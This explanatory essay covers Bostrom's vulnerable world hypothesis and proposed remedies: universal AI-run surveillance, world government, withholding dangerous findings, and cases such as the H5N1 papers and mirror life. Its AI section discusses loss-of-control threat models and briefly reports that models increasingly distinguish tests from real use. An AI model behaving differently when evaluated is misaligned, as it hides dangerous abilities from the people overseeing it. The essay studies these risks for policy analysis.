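# Governance responses to a vulnerable world: monitoring, access limits, security standards, powers to stop and international agreements

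## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the measures it calls for

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first acquires far stronger policing, far stronger global governance, or both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

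Societies mostly deal with the harms of a technology after it has arrived. Cars, for example, came before seat belts. This approach fails if a future invention causes its worst harm before anyone can respond, so protective measures would have to be in place beforehand. Many such measures have been proposed for artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and some already exist. They include surveillance, secrecy about dangerous findings, screening of materials, tests of AI models, limits on who may use those models, security standards, powers to halt a developer, and treaties with inspections. Whether any of these would be enough depends on the kind of danger, so Bostrom's classification of dangers is the place to start.

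### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white, and no black one so far. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than wise policy, and adds that nobody can put a ball back.

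His main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Mainly because of that difficulty, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no other group does. He then imagines that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

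Szilard could try to keep the discovery quiet, but other physicists would soon make it too. The US government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possession. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. All of this could happen even if nobody in 1933 had chosen badly, because the difficulty of building a bomb depends on physics, and people could learn how difficult it was only by inventing one.

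### The exact claim

In the formal version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
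- Limited global governance. States have no dependable way to solve problems that require them to act together, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status and comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for devastation. The event must be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and as a share of population it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the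 harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who distrust state surveillance would accept a good deal of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

A vulnerability can close, for instance when someone invents a defense. Institutions can also change enough that the dangerous capability no longer leads to catastrophe, which Bostrom calls stabilizing the world against the vulnerability. So civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true.

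### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are the model of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the people no penalty would deter, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use for the world to be vulnerable. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape and the world might not count as vulnerable. But one successful team is enough if it makes a germ that kills billions after a single release, and he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. When each attack does less damage, it takes more attackers to devastate civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which among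 eight billion people means more than 8,000. He cites no data for that rate, but a rate ten times lower would still leave 800 people, and the scenario requires only a few hundred ruined cities.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to do something enormously destructive, even if none of them are fanatics. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which gave each a reason not to shoot first. Missile submarines were especially helpful because strategists widely believed that an attacker could not eliminate the other side's fleet. That belief may have been wrong. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the US knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If both sides had found submarines easy to track and missile launches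 hard to detect, whichever side fired first would have come through relatively unscathed, and fear that the other side would fire first could have been enough to start a war.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but many have reasons to do a little, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

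The last type, Type-0, is a technology with a hidden risk that ruins its inventors by accident. In the example, "surprising strangelets", a particle-physics experiment sets off a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, give or take two. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

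Bostrom limits Type-0 to cases in which even well-coordinated actors would have mistakenly gone ahead with a dangerous technology. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have tested it for fear that Hitler would build one first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as Type-2a, even though nobody wanted it, because rivalry led them to take the risk.

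### Steering technology and changing motives

Bostrom dismisses stopping all invention as a solution that is possible only in theory, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favorable to differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defense is most useful if it arrives before the weapon. He would have scientists avoid work on laser methods of enriching uranium, which need less energy and smaller plants, and hesitate before improving DNA synthesis machines, while working harder on outbreak monitoring and on ways to detect secret weapons programs. He answers the objection that somebody else will build the technology anyway by saying that a researcher whose work made no difference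 to the date of a discovery would be wasting the effort.

The principle has two weaknesses. It assumes that people have some idea of how dangerous a technology will be before anyone invents it. And where destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defense, the principle only delays the danger.

People can disagree strongly about which technologies to slow, as they do about AI. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom himself considers the years of life that waiting could lose. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and aging. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, then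 launching at once gives more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, many of his scenarios favor moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also counts only people who already exist. He granted in an interview with Gulan Media (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026) that someone who values future generations equally might favor a more patient approach.

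Another approach is to change what people want, but this does little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. It might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilization only if the number needed to destroy it lies between the new total and the old one. Those totals differ by a factor of two, or 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and the full range covers nearly four, so the chance that the number falls between them is about 8 per cent.

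Motives matter more in Type-2a vulnerabilities, where a handful of governments decide. A safe first strike would alarm nobody if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. A Type-2b vulnerability requires an incentive strong enough to tempt about half the world, and Bostrom suspects that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income would be enough. Doubling people's resistance to temptation would help only where the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

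### Why the usual precautions are partial

Most existing safety policy consists of narrower measures, and Bostrom thinks each is worthwhile against some threats and useless against others. Secrecy can delay the spread of an idea, but it cannot stop someone else from having it, and trying to persuade colleagues to keep quiet may reveal the danger. Limits on access work when a technology needs something rare, as real nuclear weapons do, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere. They can still delay misuse. A new biological technique may require specialized equipment and training for some years, and background checks in the relevant laboratories would then keep out some of the people most likely to misuse it.

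Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, so it would not stop the apocalyptic residual, who by definition do not fear it, even if the police caught every offender afterwards. One developer's caution helps little if a rival presses on. It helps most against a Type-0 risk, but even then only if less careful actors do not follow. Risk assessment protects people only if it leads to other measures, and it can add to the danger by producing knowledge that others misuse.

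### Preventive policing and global governance

Two general remedies remain, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing, as Bostrom defines it, means that a state can intercept nearly every highly illegal act before anyone carries it out. How much surveillance this takes depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. In his extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. Global governance means the ability to reliably make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse or cheat. If a nuclear first strike became safe for the attacker, a global authority with this ability could order every nuclear weapon dismantled and send inspectors as intrusive as the job required.

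| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy mass destruction | Essential, since deterrence fails | Also essential if some states will not police their own territory |
| Type-2a: powerful actors with incentives to destroy | Little help, and possibly harmful, since tighter domestic control can strengthen states for war | Essential |
| Type-2b: many small harms that add up | Often unnecessary, since states can penalize offenders afterwards | Essential where states free-ride on the efforts of others |
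| Type-0: hidden catastrophic risk | No direct help | Can spread caution, but only if someone suspects the risk |

The most demanding case is a germ that anyone could make and that would kill billions. A single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger all the others. Bostrom likens such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He concludes that the two remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Type-0 looks like the main exception, because it is defined as a case in which the decision-makers coordinated well and still went ahead.

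### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no time limit, so going a long time without a black ball would not refute it. The relevant quantity for policy is the probability of a black ball in the coming decades, and he gives no figure for that.

Bostrom does not reach an overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason to favor them, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He leaves most of the reasons against them, such as the danger of tyranny, outside his analysis. He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely: better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, stricter customer checks by suppliers,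 and closer oversight of laboratories. He warns that these measures cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

### Where AI fits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Many rules need a numerical threshold, and they often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it has to test for capabilities. Training produces the model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download,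 and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

AI could create all four types of vulnerability, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The clearest Type-1 worry is that a model could guide people without expertise through making a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. That is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models can give such help. The safeguards also matter only while they stay on, and users can strip them from an open-weight model. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to seven months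 behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the same gap held in biology, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a safeguarded closed model would be available within a year in a model anyone could download.

Bostrom's own AI example, in a 2019 footnote, is a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer in a race to superintelligence may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. AI might also upset the military balance directly, for example through vast swarms of killer drones.

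Whether the risk that an advanced system escapes human control is Type-0 depends on why developers go ahead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system already has the abilities, resources and permissions to cause such a loss, and would need only a malfunction or misalignment (goals that differ from those its developers intended) to do so. People have been warning about this risk for years, so if developers go ahead mainly because their rivals will, the case resembles the Manhattan Project gamble, and the remedy is an agreement among the rivals. It would be Type-0 only if everyone, rivals or not, sincerely judged a system safe and was mistaken. That could also happen, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

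Type-2b is the least developed of the four. In the February 2026 Gulan Media interview, Bostrom mentioned systemic problems that might arise when many AI-powered organizations compete, each for ordinary reasons, but nobody has shown how such harms would together come close to his threshold. He also said AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization.

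AI may also change how fast people draw from the urn. If it speeds up research in general, new weapons and new defenses will both come sooner, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects that the resulting challenges would come far faster than the world's institutions can handle. An aligned superintelligence might help, and Bostrom hopes it could counter new bioweapons and help states avoid war. But someone would have to build it safely before the weapons arrived.

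## Universal surveillance and world government as general remedies

Preventive policing and global governance are general remedies because they don't depend on knowing beforehand which technology will be the black ball. A state that can intercept nearly every serious crime can also intercept the use of a weapon nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom describes the surveillance in enough detail for readers to check some of the numbers.

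### The High-tech Panopticon

The Panopticon's cameras and microphones sit on a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses a government might find for it. The system works in four steps:

1. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio all day and night.
2. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
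3. When the software detects something suspicious, it forwards the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

People could remove the tag only where other sensors covered them, as they would in most buildings and vehicles. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them, and both software and human supervisors would watch the officers. Encryption would offer no protection, since the cameras would capture whatever the wearer typed or read.

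The second step depends most on AI. Watching one person around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, so no state could watch everyone with human staff. AI models can now transcribe speech and describe video, so a state can review recordings that it could never have paid people to watch. But the Panopticon also has to recognize preparations for a kind of attack that has never happened, which is much harder than labeling ordinary activities.

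### What it would cost

Bostrom thinks the cost of the system might fall to about $140 per person per year, and he calculates that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 would cover the tag, the data transmission, the computing and the officers, and works out at 1.6 cents per person per hour. Bostrom does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019.

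Whether the total stays under 1 per cent depends on how one measures GDP. The output figures below come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Purchasing power parity adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries.

| | 2019 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Cost at $140 per person | $1.08 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| World output at market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $126.3 trillion |
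| Cost as a share of that output | 1.2 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| World output at purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| Cost as a share of that output | 0.8 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

In 2019 the claim was true only at purchasing power parity. It is now also true at market exchange rates, but partly because of inflation. If the $140 is in 2019 dollars and is adjusted for inflation, the share at market rates is still about 1.1 per cent.

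Poorer countries would also have to spend a larger share of their output than the average. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, the system would take 14 per cent of output, and richer countries would probably have to cover most of that, because a single unmonitored country could be enough for a disaster. Money is not the main obstacle, however, because the system, if it works as advertised, might in Bostrom's view pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes.

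### False alarms and missed plotters

At Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 would-be destroyers. Suppose that the software detects all of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It would then flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real target. Almost every alarm would be false, even though the software classified 99.9 per cent of innocent people correctly, because innocent people so greatly outnumber would-be destroyers.

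Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners, and the system could misjudge at most one innocent person in 10,000. He also mentions milder policies, such as barring suspects from buying the materials needed for an attack, or making only people on a watch list wear the surveillance tags.

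Human review would cut an error rate of one in 1,000 to the required one in 10,000 if the officers dismissed nine out of ten false alarms and never dismissed a real one. Staffing also looks manageable. If the software judged everyone afresh each day, it would produce 8 million false alarms a day, which about 167,000 officers could review in eight-hour shifts at ten minutes per alarm. But daily judgments also give the system 365 chances a year to make a mistake about each person, so imprisoning no more than one innocent person in 10,000 over a year would require an error rate, after review, of about one in 3.65 million per day.

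The system would also miss some plotters. If it caught 99.9 per cent of the 8,000, it would miss eight. Civilization would probably survive eight people with easily made nuclear bombs, but it might not survive one person with a germ that kills billions. Lowering the software's threshold for flagging people would catch more plotters but also raise more false alarms. Measuring how many plotters the software misses would be very hard, because there are few real cases to test it on and plotters would try to look ordinary. The officers are a risk as well. At one per million, a randomly chosen staff of 167,000 has about a one in six chance of including someone who wants to destroy civilization, and such a person would have a good reason to apply for the job.

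These calculations weaken the case for universal surveillance, but they do not affect whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true and surveillance is too inaccurate to work, the world is in more danger than Bostrom supposes.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight, as someone who accepts the hypothesis might still prefer to do, because the warning could come too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger looking for readers might work out how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, but the Panopticon would take many years to build.

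Bostrom expects international cooperation to be slow. Governments have to agree on the problem, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one holdout joins, another country may have changed its mind. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom grants that states dealt successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol.

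Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for intense surveillance early and leaving most of it unused. The obvious objection is that a later government could switch it on. He quotes a warning about compulsory home cameras that officials activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people took over. This worry has some basis even in democracies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament inquiry that documented democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens.

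Bostrom has three replies. First, designers could require several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, and could show officials only the information they each need. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Third, even if the system made tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth the risk.

The first conflicts with the timing argument, because each additional body that must consent makes it harder to switch the system on within hours. The second depends on the safeguards surviving the panic, when a frightened government might remove them and keep the cameras. The third is a judgment about two probabilities that nobody knows. Also, nobody would learn a standby system's real error rate until it was monitoring real people, and by then the emergency would have begun.

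### Is the world really vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more destructive. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, germs, planes or hacking, though people often claim there is one. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that an individual working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapon lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

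This is one of the few objections about the danger itself. The lack of a trend is a reason to think a Type-1 black ball, the kind that makes mass destruction easy for individuals, is less likely in the next few decades. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because one discovery could break the pattern. It also does not apply to Type-2a dangers, since states can afford large support teams.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen explains why a safe past may be weak evidence of a safe future. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. Once they learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, they could ignite the sand. The burning magnesium would break down the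 carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire could consume everything it reached. Until shortly before the disaster, the inhabitants would have had every reason to think their world was safe. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example needs only to be plausible.

Some people argue that if an easy catastrophe were possible, nature would have produced it already. Nielsen points out that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while scientists search deliberately. He uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the view that, even without stronger governance, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it.

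A different response is to accept that black balls exist and speed up invention in the hope of finding antidotes. If there is one black ball and one antidote, and people draw them one at a time in random order, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw both at once, the world never has the black ball without the antidote. More researchers and faster progress would then reduce the risk without requiring anyone to wear a surveillance tag.

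But this assumes that every black ball has an antidote, which nobody has shown. It also equates discovering a defense with deploying it, when defenders would have to get a vaccine to billions of people to stop a germ that an attacker needs to make only once. The argument is most convincing for defenses that people can install before they know the threat, such as better air filtration. It does show, though, that surveillance looks indispensable partly because Bostrom defines a black ball in a way that excludes inventions that good vaccines could contain.

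Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases, citing the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters call for more government and others call for less, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom can answer that he offers only one consideration among many, but his paper largely sets aside the disasters governments cause, so it cannot show that stronger government would make the world safer overall.

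### A world government that nobody can replace

The global governance Bostrom has in mind would only have to prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, reckless races to develop dangerous technologies, and the worst cases of states ruining something they share. It would not have to be democratic. He says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower would in theory be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

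The most serious objection is that the wrong people might take control of such a government and never lose it. Bostrom raises this objection himself and notes that the rulers might forbid any experiment that could reveal a better system. Dictatorships today can lose wars, fall behind their rivals or drive their people abroad. A world government would have no rivals, and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" against it.

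AI could also remove checks on rulers, who now depend on the obedience of soldiers and the output of workers. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an AI police force that reliably suppresses resistance and robots that replace workers, so that a ruler could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. He adds that such a ruler would often have less reason to do so, because the ruler would already be secure and rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living.

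One possible answer is to leave some countries outside the system as refuges from tyranny. That could work for Type-2b dangers, where the world can tolerate a few polluters. It fails against a germ that one person could release, because that person could take refuge there too. The argument for global control is strongest for dangers of this kind, and because they rule out refuges, the danger of a government that nobody can escape is also greatest for them.

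If a world government had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The rate is invented, and a world without such a government also runs risks that accumulate. But humanity could not recover from a permanent tyranny, whereas it might recover, as it has from past wars and plagues, from a disaster at Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of people killed. Accepting the risk of tyranny for protection against a black ball therefore looks much better if the black ball would cause extinction or repeated devastation than if it would cause a single disaster at the threshold.

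Hanson's *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* also describes a danger that does not require evil rulers. He compares a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time the mood is suicidal. Living to 83 would take about a thousand safe months in a row. When one of many independent powers destroys itself, through despair or bad judgment, others take its place, but nothing could replace a world government. One reader replied that political moods do not change at random, and that in a democracy a dangerous mood has to last through several years of elections before it controls the legislature. That is a good answer for a government with working elections, but it is less reassuring about a single leader with emergency powers, which a response within hours might require.

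Finally, a government that could prevent a catastrophe might not choose to. Many governments have the authority to tax pollution but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the people who benefit are well organized. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, since stopping mass murder is far more popular than taxing fuel. It fits better when the dangerous technology is also useful to the rulers. A world government would need advanced AI to run the surveillance, and Bostrom suggests it might keep nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to break away. It would then hold two of the technologies people fear most, with nobody outside to restrain it.

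### Less drastic versions

Nielsen shares the fear of Big Brother but asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some institutional, that it can stop catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He also sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives.

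The comparison with companies is weak evidence because Apple cannot imprison anyone, as Nielsen acknowledges, and its customers can buy another phone. He leaves the design of such a system to later work, so for now it is a research goal.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are. Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual also implies that doubling it would raise the risk by only something like 5 or 10 per cent. The same reasoning weakens Ćirković's proposal to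 reduce the residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers.

Ćirković's second proposal is to look inside the urn. Researchers would map possible technologies and the connections between them, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can recognize the black balls and leave them alone. He compares this to calling a mechanic, who can repair a car without replacing every part because he knows what each part does and which ones tend to fail. But mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars, while researchers have no known black ball to learn from. A good map would also help the apocalyptic residual find black balls, so its makers would have to decide who could read it.

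## Withholding dangerous findings

Anyone who finds something dangerous has to decide whom to tell. Secrecy requires only that the people who know keep quiet, which seems easier to arrange than surveillance cameras or world government. But those people often don't know who else has made the same discovery.

### Szilard's dilemma

In Bostrom's thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that is easy to make, Szilard tries to talk other physicists out of publishing on chain reactions. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but if he does, more people will know how to make the bomb. The colleagues he most needs to warn are those most likely to have the idea themselves and best able to use a hint.

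The real Szilard had a somewhat easier task, because his secret was only a step toward a weapon. After German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, he asked physicists in New York and Paris to hold back any evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and published its results in March and April 1939. The Americans then released their own papers, ending the restraint after only weeks. Within days of the April paper, the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives.

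A second attempt went better in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back those that might help Germany. Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German team got the same measurement wrong in 1941, and the German project relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since some German scientists suspected the mistake but thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

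Withholding research can also alert rivals to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1939 one laboratory was enough to end the agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) argues that the same problem arises even among people who all want what is best for everyone. If each person acts on their own judgment, someone will take a harmful step more often than is good for the group.

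Suppose that *n* groups have made the same discovery and that publishing it would do harm. Each group wrongly judges publication safe with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the finding comes out with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent chance of error for each, that is about 64 per cent. To bring the total down to 5 per cent, each group's chance of error would have to fall to about 1 in 390.

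Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the group that publishes a dangerous finding tends to be the one that most underestimates its danger. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse gives another example, the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which needed only one person to think it was a good idea.

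The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups err independently. If all 20 relied on the same expert, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 5 per cent. Real research groups read the same papers but differ in temperament and ambition, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

### Deferring to the group

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in their position would not. They consider three ways to follow it: discussing the evidence before acting, adjusting one's judgment to account for the curse, and deferring to a group's decision even while disagreeing with it.

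Discussion works well for geoengineering, where the plan is no secret. Discussing a dangerous discovery raises Szilard's dilemma again, because other groups can't weigh the evidence without seeing it, and showing it to them spreads the dangerous information.

A group can correct its own judgment without telling anyone, by reasoning that its choice matters only if the other 19 have kept silent and that their silence is some evidence of danger. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent. But a group that sees no publications cannot tell whether the others judged the finding dangerous or never made it.

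Deferring to a majority vote would make mistaken publication very unlikely if voters' errors were independent. With 20 voters who each err 5 per cent of the time, the chance is less than one in a billion. However, every voter must first learn the secret, and any of them could leak it.

The principle can also suppress beneficial findings. If each of 20 groups recognizes a beneficial finding 95 per cent of the time, the finding is almost certain to appear when any group may publish, but appears only 36 per cent of the time when all must agree. So *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* can reasonably object that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. A strict unanimity rule makes sense only for the rare findings whose harm would far exceed the benefits of everything else the rule suppressed.

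### Three attempts at restraint

Scientists, companies and governments have tried to hold back dangerous work at least three times in the past 15 years. In 2011 two teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and withheld the details.

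| Case | Who decided | On what authority | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | A US advisory board, then the scientists and two journals | Advice only in the US; export law in the Netherlands | About half a year for the papers, one year for the experiments |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, followed by others in the field | Reputation, and funders' control of grants | Two years so far, with the technology probably still years away |
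| Cryptography | The companies, together with the US government | Control of their own models, and government requests | Months so far, though outsiders guessed part of the secret within days |

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the flu teams' conclusions without the methods. By then one of the teams had already described its work at a conference. Public health laboratories might have needed the details to recognize dangerous strains, and nobody had a workable way to give them to those laboratories alone. A meeting at the World Health Organization favored full publication after a delay. In March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation after reviewing revised versions of the papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The Dutch government required the Dutch team to get an export license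 before sending its paper abroad, and the team did so under protest. Both papers were published by the end of June.

The mirror-life group took the opposite approach and published its warning, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of its members had hoped to build mirror organisms. The group feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. It thought creating one would take at least a decade and great effort, so a public warning gave an attacker little immediate help. The warning could also reach the researchers and funders whose cooperation the group needed. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, since mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful drugs. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still had no plan for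 the risk. As far as anyone knows, researchers have refrained from making mirror bacteria, but so far almost nobody has had to give up something within reach.

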